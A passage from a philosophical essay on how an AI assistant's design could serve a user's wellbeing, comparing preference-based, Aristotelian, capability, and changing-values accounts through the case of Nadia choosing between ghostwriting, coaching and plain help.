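Under the hybrid view, ghostwriting never scores more than 2, however much it pleases Nadia afterwards, because her approval can't replace the ability she has lost. This improves on judging by final preferences, under which ghostwriting tied with coaching. But the result depends on what the designer counts as a good, and someone who thinks a steady flow of finished pieces is worthwhile whoever writes them would reject it. The hybrid view also doesn't settle the choice between coaching and plain help, because it leaves open whether Nadia has to welcome the change beforehand or afterwards.

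### Informed preferences or interests as a target

Gabriel lists six things an AI system could aim to follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, her informed preferences, her interests, and values. He takes a person's interests to be what is objectively best for her. His examples come close to a list of goods and include health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He also mentions work in economics that bases welfare on what people can do and be.

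Gabriel thinks informed preferences would spare people many errors that come from ignorance and poor reasoning, and might bring a system closer to what they really want. But the system would have to filter the preferences it observes, so it would no longer simply be inferring them from behaviour. The filter would also leave some dangerous wants in place. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed, reason flawlessly about means and still aim to harm herself or others. Some philosophers reply that a rational person also chooses worthwhile ends, which would rule out a life spent counting blades of grass. Gabriel thinks they disagree too much about which ends are worthwhile for this to guide a designer.

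Gabriel finds more agreement about interests. Most people accept some core elements of wellbeing, though these vary somewhat between places and periods, and researchers can collect evidence about what makes lives go well. A system that looked after its user's interests wouldn't help her to harm herself, and one that respected everyone's interests would be less likely to harm other people. He therefore proposes, as a rough limit on acceptable AI, that it should not act against human interests. He doesn't think this is enough, because stealing may be in someone's interest without being permissible, and a system that affects many people also needs a fair way to weigh their interests against each other. He ultimately favours moral principles that can combine a person's own direction with objective constraints.

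Gabriel is probably right that people agree more about interests than about which ends are rational, although Nadia's free evenings show how quickly people can start to disagree once they have to weigh the goods against each other. His proposal to use interests as a limit partly avoids this problem, because people would only have to agree on what counts as serious damage. Laukkonen and colleagues also want people and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing a system should pursue. They warn that a system with hidden values could push users towards a narrow range of goals while presenting this as kindness.

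The designer of Nadia's assistant would have to argue that a fall from 4 to 2 in her ability to write alone seriously harms someone who set out to become a good writer. If he succeeds, ghostwriting is ruled out. Nadia could then choose between coaching and plain help, and she would choose better if she knew how a year of each was likely to change her.

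## The Aristotelian standard of developed powers

A designer who puts skill on a list of goods still has to explain why skill is good for Nadia, and why it should ever outweigh a steady flow of finished pieces. Aristotle's explanation is that a person lives well by using her human powers well over a whole life. On this view, an assistant that keeps Nadia content while those powers waste away is failing her, even if she never complains.

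### The function argument

In *From Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle begins by observing that people do most things for the sake of something else. A craftsman makes a bridle so that someone can ride, and cavalry ride so that an army can win. If people wanted everything only as a means, each want would only lead to another, so Aristotle looks for an end that they always choose for itself. He adds that this end must be enough to make life lack nothing for a person living among family, friends and fellow citizens. People agree to call it *eudaimonia*, but they disagree about what it is.

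Several popular answers don't meet these conditions. Wealth is useful only for getting other things. Honour depends more on those who give it than on the person who receives it. Even a good character isn't enough, since someone could have one and sleep through his whole life.

To find a better answer, Aristotle asks whether human beings have a function, as an eye has the function of seeing. His argument has five steps:

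1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. This holds for a flute-player or a sculptor.
2. Human beings have a function too. It would be odd if carpenters and tanners had one, and hands and feet had one, but a human being as such had none.
3. This function must be peculiar to human life. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves activity guided by reason. That includes thinking, and also feeling and desire so far as they can listen to reason.
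4. To do something well is to do it with the excellence that belongs to it. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good lyre-player plays it well.
5. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with excellence, over a complete life.

"Soul" here means whatever makes a living thing alive. The Greek word for excellence, usually translated as "virtue," covers wisdom and understanding as well as courage and generosity.

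The second step is the easiest to doubt. Carpenters have a function because other people need tables, but nobody gave human beings a job. Aristotle's defenders answer that by "function" he means only the activity that makes up a human life. The third step is also doubtful, because it's hard to see why the human good must be something no other animal shares. If dolphins turned out to reason, reasoning would be no less good for us. Modern Aristotelians can drop this requirement and still conclude that a good life consists in using human powers well.

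That conclusion makes flourishing an activity. Aristotle remarks that the crown at the Olympic Games goes to those who compete, and a stronger man who stays out wins nothing. Similarly, a writer who could write well but never does misses the good her skill makes possible. Acting well also depends on things outside a person's control, including friends, some money and freedom from great misfortune. And because the good belongs to a complete life, one good year is not enough to show that someone has flourished, just as "one swallow does not make a summer". A designer can therefore judge Nadia's year with an assistant only by what it contributes to the rest of her life.

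### Habit and pleasure

People aren't born with excellences of character, but human nature allows them to acquire these through practice. A stone, by contrast, can't learn to rise, however often someone throws it into the air. People become just by acting justly, as builders learn to build by building. Practice can also make people worse, since playing the lyre produces both good and bad players. So a designer has to ask what an assistant gives its user practice in. When the assistant ghostwrites for Nadia, she practises taking notes and approving drafts.

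Aristotle says that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at another person's suggestion, but is a grammarian only if he produces it from his own knowledge of grammar. By this test, the piece that an assistant ghostwrites from Nadia's notes may be excellent without being an exercise of her skill.

Aristotle then contrasts craft with just action. The goodness of a craft's product lies in the product itself, so it only has to turn out well. Acting justly requires more, because the person must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. A defender of ghostwriting could fairly conclude from this that Nadia's readers lose nothing if the piece is good. But her wellbeing depends on what the year does for her as well as on the quality of the pieces, and the grammarian's test is the relevant one for her skill.

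In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that pleasure accompanies good activity and completes it, as a bloom completes people in the prime of youth. An activity is most pleasant when the power behind it is in good condition and has something worthy to work on. Pleasure also improves the activity it belongs to, so people who enjoy geometry become better at it. Pleasures from other activities get in the way. Someone who loves the flute can't follow an argument while a flute is playing, and theatre audiences eat more sweets when the actors are poor.

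Pain also hinders an activity. Aristotle's example is a man who doesn't write because he finds writing unpleasant. Nadia's initial dislike of criticism is therefore a problem for coaching. If the exercises never became enjoyable, she would probably stop doing them when the year ended. A coach who follows Aristotle has to care whether she enjoys the work, even though enjoyment isn't its whole purpose.

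Aristotle also has to distinguish the enjoyment of writing from the enjoyment of praise. He contrasts a friend, who keeps us company for our good, with a flatterer, who does it for our pleasure. We praise the friend and reproach the flatterer, which he takes as evidence that pleasures differ in worth. He adds that nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much they enjoyed what children enjoy. An assistant that persuaded Nadia to lower her expectations would be offering her a mild form of that life, in which she would be content but her abilities would stay less developed.

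### Modern versions

Philosophers and economists have developed Aristotle's idea in ways that would lead to different AI assistants. The philosopher Richard Kraut, who calls his version developmentalism, holds that living things do well by developing and using their natural powers. For people, these include powers of thought, feeling, sensation, movement and social life, and a person flourishes when she develops them and enjoys using them. Seeing and running count even though other animals do both. Because flourishing includes enjoyment, Nadia would not flourish by using a skill she hated using. This partly answers the objection that a theory of this kind can count something as good for a person even if it doesn't appeal to her.

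Thomas Hurka's perfectionism puts more weight on achievement. He holds that a good life develops to a high degree the properties that make human beings human, which are of three broad kinds: physical powers, the reason we use to gain knowledge, and the reason we use to carry out our aims. Pleasure isn't one of them. Hurka offers this as a theory of which lives are good and declines to frame it as a theory of wellbeing, so a designer who borrows it for Nadia must argue separately that a more accomplished life would be better for her. Under this theory, people should also develop their powers as far as they can. That could justify an assistant that drives Nadia well beyond the ability she needs, even if she loses other things she enjoys.

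Amartya Sen developed the capability approach as an alternative to judging people's lives by their income or satisfaction. He distinguishes functionings, which are what a person does and is, from capabilities, which are the functionings she is really free to achieve. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat. Sen doesn't fix a list of the capabilities that matter because he wants public discussion to settle it. Martha Nussbaum, who draws more directly on Aristotle, lists ten, including health, practical reason, affiliation with others and play. She argues that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each. In her view, governments should secure people's opportunity to use these capabilities but leave them free not to.

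A capability in this sense is broader than a skill. If Nadia can use her assistant whenever she likes, she gains the capability to publish good pieces even as her ability to write them alone falls from 4 to 2. A capability theorist could count that as progress, just as a bicycle lets someone travel farther. But Nadia keeps this capability only while the company offers the service at a price she can afford. She also set out to write pieces herself, and the new capability is to have them written. So a capability theorist can judge ghostwriting clearly only after somebody has decided which of these functionings matters.

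### A standard for the species or for the individual

A species standard measures how far a person has developed the powers characteristic of human beings, while an individual standard measures how far she has developed and used her own powers, given her talents and history. Under a species standard, a writing ability of 7 counts the same in anyone's life, but under an individual standard it matters that Nadia started at 4 and set out to be a writer.

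Aristotle's function argument is about human beings in general, but he also says that a doctor treats the health of a particular man, and that a boxing teacher presumably doesn't teach all his pupils the same style. An amount of food that is too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, would be too much for a beginner. In these examples the treatment, the style and the amount vary with the person, but the aim stays the same. Aristotle therefore gives a designer good reason to tailor coaching to each user, but much less reason to think that what is ultimately good differs from user to user.

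In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill compared human nature to a tree that grows according to its own inward forces, in contrast to a machine built to a model. The Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* uses the passage to argue that flourishing has to come from a person's own activity, so no outside system can produce it by optimising her life. If people's inward forces differ, what counts as growth for one person may not be growth for another.

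Neither standard is enough alone. A species standard doesn't distinguish the development that suits a novelist from what suits a biologist, and an individual standard works poorly for someone whose history has been narrow. A girl whom nobody taught to read has no history as a reader, but we know that learning to read would be good for her because we know what reading does for human beings. The most plausible developmental standard therefore combines the two. We can use human nature to identify the broad powers and help us recognise growth and decay, and use a person's own talents, commitments and circumstances to judge which forms of those powers belong in her life.

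Ober and Tasioulas (2024) defend a version with room for this variety in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, a white paper from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They treat knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure as separate goods with no single value underlying them. A research scientist and a care worker can both live good lives, and often several choices are equally acceptable. They therefore reject Aristotle's tendency to rank a life of intellectual contemplation above the rest.

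### An economic and an Aristotelian assistant

Some AI researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, propose that a machine should learn people's objectives by watching what they do and then help achieve them. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, ask what such a machine should assume about the people it watches. An economic assistant assumes that a rational person has stable, consistent preferences and chooses suitable means of satisfying them, while an Aristotelian assistant assumes that a rational person must also have good ends.

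Russell places Aristotle on the economic side, because Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. Sparks and Wright disagree, and explain the remark using Aristotle's comparison of deliberation with geometry. A geometer who wants to draw a square inside a circle looks for steps that make up a proper construction. If no construction of the figure exists, she can't find good steps towards it. In the same way, nobody can deliberate well towards a bad end. An orator aims at good persuasion, which he can't achieve by manipulating his audience.

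They compare the two assistants in four cases. In one, Ebenezer wants only money. He works tirelessly, neglects his relationships and other interests, and is perfectly consistent about it. The economic assistant would check carefully that he isn't mistaken about his preferences and then help him get richer. The Aristotelian assistant would judge that his goal is damaging his life. It would treat his true objective as wealth in Aristotle's sense, which means the right amount of money, handled well and compatible with the rest of a good life.

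It seems more honest to say that Ebenezer wants too much money than that he secretly wants a moderate amount. Sparks and Wright allow for this because they separate interpreting a person's objectives from helping with them. Ebenezer can have full authority over what the assistant records as his wishes but less over what it helps him do.

Sherlock uses a drug although he judges that he shouldn't. He isn't compelled by an overwhelming desire, and he knows how the drug is harming him. The economic assistant has to decide what he truly prefers. It might go by what he says and help him stop, or go by what he does and help him come to terms with using. The Aristotelian assistant would see *akrasia*, or weakness of will, in which a person's objectives show in his judgement rather than in his actions, so it would help him act on his judgement. This is the best of the four cases for the Aristotelian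 side, because Sherlock already condemns the habit himself and the assistant doesn't need to appeal to an ideal of its own.

Sparks and Wright point out that distinguishing first-order from second-order preferences doesn't tell the economic assistant which of Sherlock's preferences to change. A defender of the assistant might say that Sherlock has a first-order preference for the drug and a second-order preference not to have that preference. This describes his conflict well, but calling a preference "second-order" only identifies what it is about, and doesn't give it authority over the other. Under the economic model, Sherlock is irrational only because his preferences clash, so he could become rational either by losing his desire for the drug or by ceasing to mind that he has it.

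If the defender adds a rule that second-order preferences always win, the worse preference can win. Someone raised to be ashamed of dancing may love to dance and wish that she didn't, and it's far from obvious that an assistant should remove her love of dancing. If the defender instead lets the stronger preference win, the assistant can affect the outcome, because an assistant that can change preferences can also change how strong they are. If soothing Sherlock's conscience is easier than treating his addiction, an assistant rewarded for ending the conflict will soothe him, as Alice's assistant soothed her worries about food. To favour Sherlock's judgement over his craving, the designer needs a reason to think that the judgement is better or represents him in a way that the craving doesn't, and consistency doesn't provide such a reason.

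Carnegie gives large sums to charity because he thinks he should, but he hates doing it. The economic assistant may see nothing to help with, since his choices match his judgement. If the assistant instead described him as having a second-order preference for giving and a first-order preference against it, it could remove the conflict by persuading him that he needn't give. Aristotle says that nobody would call a man generous unless he enjoyed being generous, so by his standard Carnegie is only self-controlled. An Aristotelian assistant might help Carnegie come to enjoy giving.

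Carnegie's own life would plausibly go better if his feelings agreed with his decisions, and he might well welcome help with that. Many readers will find such help meddlesome, and some will admire him more for giving when it hurts, but their admiration is a moral judgement about him, which is separate from the question of his wellbeing.

Emma daydreams about parties and love affairs and acts on whim. One day she gives money to a person in need, and the next day she ignores someone in a similar position. Both assistants would help her reflect, but for different reasons. The economic assistant would expect her to discover settled preferences she already had. The Aristotelian assistant would treat her as someone who hasn't learned which ends are worth having or formed the habits to pursue them, so it would try to teach her.

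Emma's case matters most for a system that changes what people want. If she has no settled preferences, the conversation will help create them. The economic assistant's questions will influence which preferences she forms, without anyone having decided what a good result would be. The designer of the Aristotelian assistant at least knows that it is educating her, and has to defend what it teaches.

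Sparks and Wright don't conclude that the Aristotelian assistant is better overall, and they expect that designers could combine it with the economic one. Their economic assistant is also fairly simple. An assistant that followed informed preferences might do better with Sherlock, whose considered judgement is already against the drug. It would probably do no better with Ebenezer, who could know all the relevant facts and still choose money. Refusing to help him would also raise questions about paternalism and about who may settle such disagreements in a plural society.

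### Tools for a person's own work

Ober and Tasioulas want people to use AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help them exercise their powers. They support handing over tedious, dangerous or demeaning work to AI, but oppose systematically replacing valuable human activity. Their view depends heavily on their idea of achievement, which they define as the valuable exercise of a person's powers in meeting a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end.

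Whether something is an achievement depends on both its difficulty and its aim. Golf is difficult, but getting a ball into a hole is a trivial aim, so Ober and Tasioulas doubt that games could replace work as a source of achievement for most people. A demanding office job that serves no purpose doesn't provide achievement either, for the same reason. They also argue that paying everyone an income wouldn't make up for the loss of work, because money doesn't replace achievement, friendship among colleagues or the self-esteem that comes from contributing. They may underrate what people achieve outside paid work, for instance by raising children or running a choir. But their account explains why a finished piece with Nadia's name on it isn't necessarily her achievement.

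The Cosmos Institute, which supported the white paper, proposes a related test of whether help extends a person's deliberation or replaces it. A map leaves the traveller to decide where to go, whereas a chatbot that makes her decisions replaces her deliberation. The test is useful for advice, but for work a designer also has to know which tasks people can benefit from handing over entirely.

### The writer and the biologist

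By this standard, coaching is best for Nadia as first described, because it raises her unaided ability from 4 to 7 and has her use it all year. Plain help leaves that ability unchanged. Ghostwriting erodes it and gives her little occasion to use what remains, even though she would come to rate ghostwriting highly, as she would coaching.

Coaching also takes up evenings she could spend with friends, and friendship exercises human powers as much as writing does. If the writing exercises left her no time for other people, they would be worse for her by the same standard. An Aristotelian coach would therefore find out what else is in her life before assigning more of them.

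Now suppose that Nadia is a biologist. Her institute wants a monthly essay for its newsletter, and for her the essay is a chore. Ghostwriting still lowers her writing ability to 2, but it also frees time for research. To compare the policies, assume that her skill as a biologist starts at 5 and ends the year at these levels:

| Policy | Writing alone | Biology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostwriting | 2 | 7 | 9 |
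| Coaching | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Plain help | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If every power counted equally, coaching would come first, and the assistant would spend the year making Nadia, a good biologist, better at writing essays. Adding up powers this way is a mistake because it ignores whose life they belong to, and biology matters more in this Nadia's life. If a point of biology counts $r$ times as much as a point of writing, ghostwriting scores $2+7r$, coaching $7+5r$ and plain help $4+6r$. Ghostwriting comes first once $r$ exceeds 2.5. These weights can't be exact, but a ratio above 2.5 is easy to believe for someone devoted to her research and indifferent to the newsletter.

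This verdict assumes that she uses the saved hours for research or something else worth doing, and that the writing is separable from the biology. Scientists often find gaps in an argument while writing it down, so an assistant that wrote her research papers might take over some of the thinking she most needs to do. If she later had to write grant applications alone, a writing ability of 2 could also hold back her research.

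A company could abuse this reasoning by treating every task as a chore. After the assistant had ghostwritten for her for a year, Nadia the writer would also say that she had little interest in writing. The designer can't distinguish the two Nadias by asking them only at the end of the year. He needs to know what each was trying to do before the assistant made writing unnecessary, and what she has done with the time since.

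### Whether a good can follow from human nature

David Hume is the usual source for the objection that statements about what is the case don't by themselves imply what ought to be. Human beings reason and make friends, but they also deceive one another and form hostile factions. Biologists can describe all of this without showing which of these tendencies people should develop.

Ober and Tasioulas reply that Aristotle never tries to derive values from neutral facts. His idea of human nature is already evaluative, because he draws it from common opinion as well as from the study of animals. They would add history, art and literature as sources. This avoids Hume's objection, but it weakens the argument against anyone who disagrees about the values. If Ebenezer thinks that competition is the core of human nature, a description that presupposes the value of friendship won't persuade him.

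The standard is more secure as a theory that people can test against cases. Aristotle himself checks his conclusion against common beliefs about happiness, because he thinks a true view will fit the facts and a false one will soon clash with them. The importance of developed powers would explain why illness is usually bad for people, why friendship is good for them, and why we wouldn't accept a child's mind for life. Ober and Tasioulas say that our account of human nature must stay open to revision, particularly through contact with people from other times and places. On this reading, the objection shows that the theory hasn't proved what the human good is, but not that the theory is false. Rival theories have the same gap, since the fact that Nadia wants or enjoys something doesn't by itself imply anything about her wellbeing.

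### Disabled lives

A species standard seems to rank people by how many human powers they have, which would put a blind person below a sighted one and someone with a severe intellectual disability lower still. Aristotle's own views add to this worry. He thought happiness was open to everyone who isn't "maimed as regards their potentiality for virtue", and he denied that women were properly equipped to deliberate about the common good. He also defended slavery by claiming that some people lack the reason to direct their own lives, although Ober and Tasioulas point out that he admitted observers couldn't tell these supposed natural slaves from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas reject these views as grossly mistaken. The views also show how easily powerful people can misjudge what others are capable of.

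An individual standard, which judges a life by how a person develops and uses her own powers, answers much of the objection. A blind woman may reason, read Braille, work and love at least as well as her sighted neighbour. The standard can still treat a painter's blindness at fifty as a loss, because painting had a place in his life. The capability approach adds that what people can do depends on their surroundings. A wheelchair user can't enter a building that has only steps, and a ramp gives her that capability without changing her body.

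This affects how a designer should use Nadia's ability score. If she had a condition that made handwriting and typing very hard, an assistant that turned her spoken thoughts into prose might be how she exercised her power to think and express herself. If so, testing her without the assistant would underestimate that power.

The objection still holds in part, because if a designer compares users with one another on a single scale of powers, some disabled people will score low however much they flourish by their own standard. The designer can avoid this by comparing each person only with her own past and with the possibilities open to her. For someone with a profound intellectual disability, the designer would ask how she exercises powers such as affection, movement and the enjoyment of music, and whether her life gives her room for them. A low score on any theory of wellbeing also does not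 make a person matter less, because wellbeing is how well her life goes for her, not her moral worth.

### Which powers to develop

People have far more potential powers than they can develop in one life. Nadia could follow an instruction to develop her powers by becoming a better writer, a better cook or a better chess player. She could also follow it by becoming very good at fraud, since fraud takes a lot of reasoning.

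Aristotle deals with fraud by distinguishing cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever aim a person sets. It becomes practical wisdom only when the aim is good, so a talented swindler is clever without being wise. This distinction relies on a judgement about good ends as well as on the development of powers. On a theory closer to Hurka's, which counts the successful pursuit of complex aims as a perfection, the main fault with fraud would have to lie elsewhere, for example in what it does to the victims.

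For the harmless alternatives, Ober and Tasioulas would consider the lack of a single answer a merit. Reason narrows the choice to a range of acceptable lives, and people form their own characters by choosing within it. Choosing is also a valuable power under this standard, so an assistant that picked Nadia's best career for her would be taking over something she has reason to do herself.

This is a good reply, but the standard, like a list of goods, doesn't specify how to weigh an evening with friends against a tenth of a point of writing skill. It is clearest when one policy damages a power central to someone's life and develops nothing comparable in its place. Ghostwriting does this to Nadia the writer, unless she fills the free evenings with something that matters as much to her. The standard somewhat favours coaching over plain help because of her ambition, though she may still have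 good reasons to prefer an easier year.

### Behaviour as evidence of a person's good

An assistant that learns from behaviour already struggles to infer what its user prefers, and the Aristotelian assistant must also work out how her choices contribute to a good life. Sparks and Wright admit that it would need more information than the economic assistant and that its conclusions would be less secure. The Cosmos Institute adds that an assistant can't learn who a person is trying to become from her conduct, which shows who she has been.

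Sparks and Wright reply that the economic model owes much of its appeal to its mathematics, and that nobody has yet built the formal tools for an Aristotelian one. With such tools, the learning problem might be manageable. That hope is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who has to release a product now.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by choosing people who live well and training the assistant to help others act as those people would. Aristotle lends this approach some support, since he makes the good person the measure of what is truly pleasant. But as Sparks and Wright observe, the designer might choose too few people, or the wrong ones, and training would pass that mistake on to the assistant.

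Their other reply, which answers worries about control, is more useful. Human excellence is partly a kind of knowledge. A compassionate person notices when someone is grieving and knows how to comfort them, relying on feelings that a machine doesn't share. The assistant therefore depends on people for its evidence about the human good, and it can't simply disregard what someone does or believes, even if that person often acts foolishly.

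Behaviour also includes more than choices. A designer can ask Nadia to write a page without help, which is better evidence of her skill than a record of the drafts she accepted. The assistant can ask what she is trying to become and let her correct what it has inferred. It needs the biologist's answers too, because both women's logs would show a user who sends in her notes each month and approves whatever comes back.

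## Judging a life whose values change

It is still unclear how a designer should use the history that separates Nadia the writer from Nadia the biologist. A person's earlier values may conflict with her later ones, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

### The poet

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) writes that from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. When he was older he had no desire to write poems, although he thought poetry no less worthwhile. He asks whether his old ambition still gives him a reason to write poems.

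Carroll and colleagues turned this into a problem for an AI assistant by adding that the poet would dislike his life. In their version, Derek wants to be a poet more than anything, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but once he is a poet he will wish it hadn't. If the assistant doesn't motivate him, he won't achieve his greatest ambition.

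The ambitious Derek has a good claim to decide. Some desires lapse when we stop having them. Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises, which usually means wanting to swim if you still feel like it by then. The ambition to be a poet isn't like that, because it was a wish to write poetry whatever he later felt. But if such wishes keep their full force, the older Parfit has a strong reason to write poems without the slightest desire to do so, and he says that most of us would find this hard to believe. (The philosopher Steven Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, has some doubts about Parfit's case for thinking that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about.)

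Derek the poet can say that he is the one who has to live the life. But if old wishes lose their force merely because a person no longer has them, it's hard to see why wishes he doesn't have yet should count in full. Parfit makes this objection to anyone who ignores past desires but insists on equal concern for present and future ones.

Parfit also thinks it matters why a desire went away. Someone who decides that an old ideal was mistaken can reasonably ignore the desires that rested on it. He can also discount ideals he expects to acquire but now thinks mistaken. In a case Parfit borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man who values spontaneity and frequent risks foresees that in twenty years he will value security and status. Parfit argues that if the man now thinks those later values worthless, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present ones.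 The man might instead expect to grow wiser, but if he believes that a particular later view will be better justified, he has in effect already adopted it. Values can also change for the worse. Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works.

So neither the earlier nor the later Derek has authority just because of when he exists. An assistant that records Nadia's goals should also record her reasons for them, and whether she would want each goal pursued even if she stopped wanting it. If she later drops a goal, the assistant should ask whether she now thinks it was a mistake or has become interested in something else.

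### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise between the selves. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves. The current self is its chief executive and has to act for all of them. She can rely on her own present beliefs, because beliefs aim at the truth and hers already take in what her earlier selves had learned. If she relied only on her own present values, the other selves would have a complaint. Pettigrew therefore takes a weighted average of how they all rate each possible future:

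$$U(s)=\sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i},\qquad \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}=1$$

Here $s$ is one way her life could go, including the values she would have at each time. $U_{s,i}$ is the rating that her self at time $i$ gives to that life, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is the weight of that self. When she isn't sure how her life will go, she multiplies each $U(s)$ by the probability of $s$ and adds up the results.

Pettigrew's character Aneri has to choose between training for the police and becoming a conservation officer. Her past and present selves rate police work at 2 and conservation at 6. But if she joins the police, her values will change to suit the job, and she will rate it at 18. Pettigrew cites research suggesting that police training itself changes recruits' values. With equal weights for her past, present and future selves, police work scores about 7.3, higher than conservation. It scores lower than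 conservation if her future self's weight is below a quarter.

Equal weights therefore favour adapting to whatever situation one is in. Pettigrew considers someone who can either make a society less oppressive or learn to value it as it is. Under equal weights, she should learn to value it if that would make her content enough, a conclusion he finds monstrous. He suggests instead that a self's weight should depend on how closely it is connected to the current one. The connection may be shared memories and beliefs, similar values, or one self having benefited from the other's sacrifices. In another of his examples, Blandine practised for years to become a musician and then suddenly wanted to study physics. Her sacrifices helped her get her university place, so Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for her to give the old ambition some weight.

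His rule tells people how to choose rationally and doesn't define wellbeing. A designer who borrows it has to assume that the weighted score also tracks what is good for the user. For Nadia, the sums are the ones for real-time preferences, except that $w$ now stands for the weight on her initial outlook and $1-w$ for the weight on her outlook at the end of the year:

$$\text{ghostwriting}=9-4w,\qquad \text{coaching}=9-5w,\qquad \text{plain help}=6$$

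Ghostwriting beats coaching at every $w$ above 0, and it beats plain help when $w$ is below 0.75. Coaching never comes first on its own. These results follow from the numbers chosen for the case. If initial Nadia had rated coaching at 5 and ghostwriting at 4, coaching would have beaten ghostwriting.

Still, the weighted calculation leaves out Nadia's ability to write and her aim of becoming a good writer. The two changed Nadias are equally content, so their ratings don't favor either policy, whatever weight they get. Her initial one-point preference therefore determines which policy scores higher, and that preference comes partly from her dislike of criticism.

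Pettigrew's own weights can differ from one option to another, so a designer might hope that they would correct this. In fact they make it worse. Counting a difference between outlooks as the straight-line distance between their three ratings, ghostwriting moves Nadia by

$$\sqrt{(9-5)^2+(2-4)^2+(5-6)^2}\approx 4.6$$

and coaching moves her by about 6.7. Since coaching changes her more, her coached self would get less weight. With a weight of 0.4 for Nadia after ghostwriting and 0.3 for Nadia after coaching, ghostwriting scores 6.6, plain help 6 and coaching 5.5. A rule meant to stop people abandoning their values too easily also counts against an education that changes them a great deal.

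The rule is more useful against a common sales pitch, "you'll be glad you did it". Nadia would be glad of whichever she had, ghostwriting or coaching, so the promise gives her no reason to choose either. Pettigrew adds that such promises rest on the wrong comparison. He imagines two options. In the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get a bowl of sorbet. In the second, the pill makes you hate sorbet, and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and then you get a bowl of the ice cream. Only the second leaves you glad of your choice, but the first is obviously better. On his account, you should ask how highly you would rate the life you would get, not whether you would then prefer it to the one you gave up.

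Sometimes a person's values only seem to have changed. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill still holds his old values and that fear keeps him from acting on them, which would explain why people in Bill's position feel torn. Brenda's values, by contrast, really have changed. She converts while she is healthy, after several days in front of a Michelangelo sculpture, and asks for a priest when she is dying some time later. Alice's request for fast food could be like either case. An assistant could ask her whether she has changed her mind about her health or is just having a bad evening, and ask again the next day if the answer matters.

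An assistant that uses weights needs a dated record of Nadia's outlook from before the work began, preferably in her own words. Pettigrew measures closeness from the current self, so if the assistant recalculated the weights every month, each change in Nadia would make her initial outlook more distant and reduce its influence. Fixing the weights at the start would prevent this, although Pettigrew doesn't think people are irrational if their weights shift.

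### The order and meaning of events

A designer is still adding up ratings, whatever weights he gives them. The philosopher David Velleman holds that the order and meaning of events affect how good a life is, so adding up its moments is not enough.

Many people prefer a life that improves to one that declines, and a designer could capture this by giving later years more weight. It's harder to capture how the events in a life relate to one another. Imagine two writers who each have five poor years followed by five good ones. One learns from her rejected drafts how to write the books that later succeed. The other learns nothing from hers, then inherits money and pays someone to write her books. Their wellbeing scores could be the same in every year, even though only the first writer's bad years helped her become good at something she cared about.

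Parfit imagines that he works for fifty years to save Venice and that a flood destroys the city after his death. On a theory that counts success in what matters most to a person, his life went less well than we had thought, because his work was in vain. Parfit thinks it is defensible either to accept or to deny this conclusion. A hedonist would deny it, since the flood changes nothing that Parfit felt.

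If Velleman is right, Nadia's discomfort in the early months of coaching plays a different role in her life than the same discomfort would in a dull job, because it is part of how she learns. Ghostwriting may also affect past years, because her earlier effort to learn to write would no longer lead to anything.

Using this as a standard has two dangers. The first is that an assistant that aimed to make every life a good story might hold people to plans they should drop, because they had already worked hard on them. Blandine may be right to leave music even if that makes her years of practice look like a detour. The second is that people can tell almost any story about a year once it is over. After a year of ghostwriting, Nadia might sincerely call it the year she learned to delegate, and a fluent assistant could write that account for her. The designer should check such a story against what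 she tried to do at the time and what she can do now.

The assistant would therefore need to remember episodes as well as ratings, for example what Nadia tried, where she got stuck and why she stopped. When she makes a new plan, it could ask how the plan relates to her earlier work. If she says there is no connection, the assistant should accept that.

### Working towards values one only partly grasps

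The philosopher Agnes Callard describes aspiration, in which a person works towards values they only partly grasp. At the start of the year, Nadia fits this description quite well. She wants to write well, but she can't yet see much of what a good writer sees in a paragraph, and she doesn't know the satisfaction of getting one right.

This makes it hard to say why she should accept coaching. Her present preferences favour plain help, and she doesn't yet have the love of writing that would make coaching a 9. She can still have a reason to accept it, because she has read prose she admires, knows her own taste is a beginner's, and expects to understand better once she has done the work. She can therefore treat her honest rating of 4 as provisional.

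Aspiration distinguishes the Nadia changed by coaching from the Nadia changed by ghostwriting, which weighting could not do. In coaching, she comes to care about something she was already trying to care about, largely through her own efforts. Ghostwriting makes her lose interest in writing, which she never set out to do. But someone else, who wanted to run a magazine and stop fussing over her own sentences, could aspire to something like the outlook that ghostwriting produces.

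In a related case from Pettigrew, Giang values seriousness in everything and considers joking with friends a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. His friend Gail strikes the balance he wants, and he expects his preferences to become more like hers if he spends time with her. An assistant that followed his current preferences would recommend serious films and wouldn't suggest seeing Gail. An assistant that treated him as an aspirant in Callard's sense would suggest that he call her.

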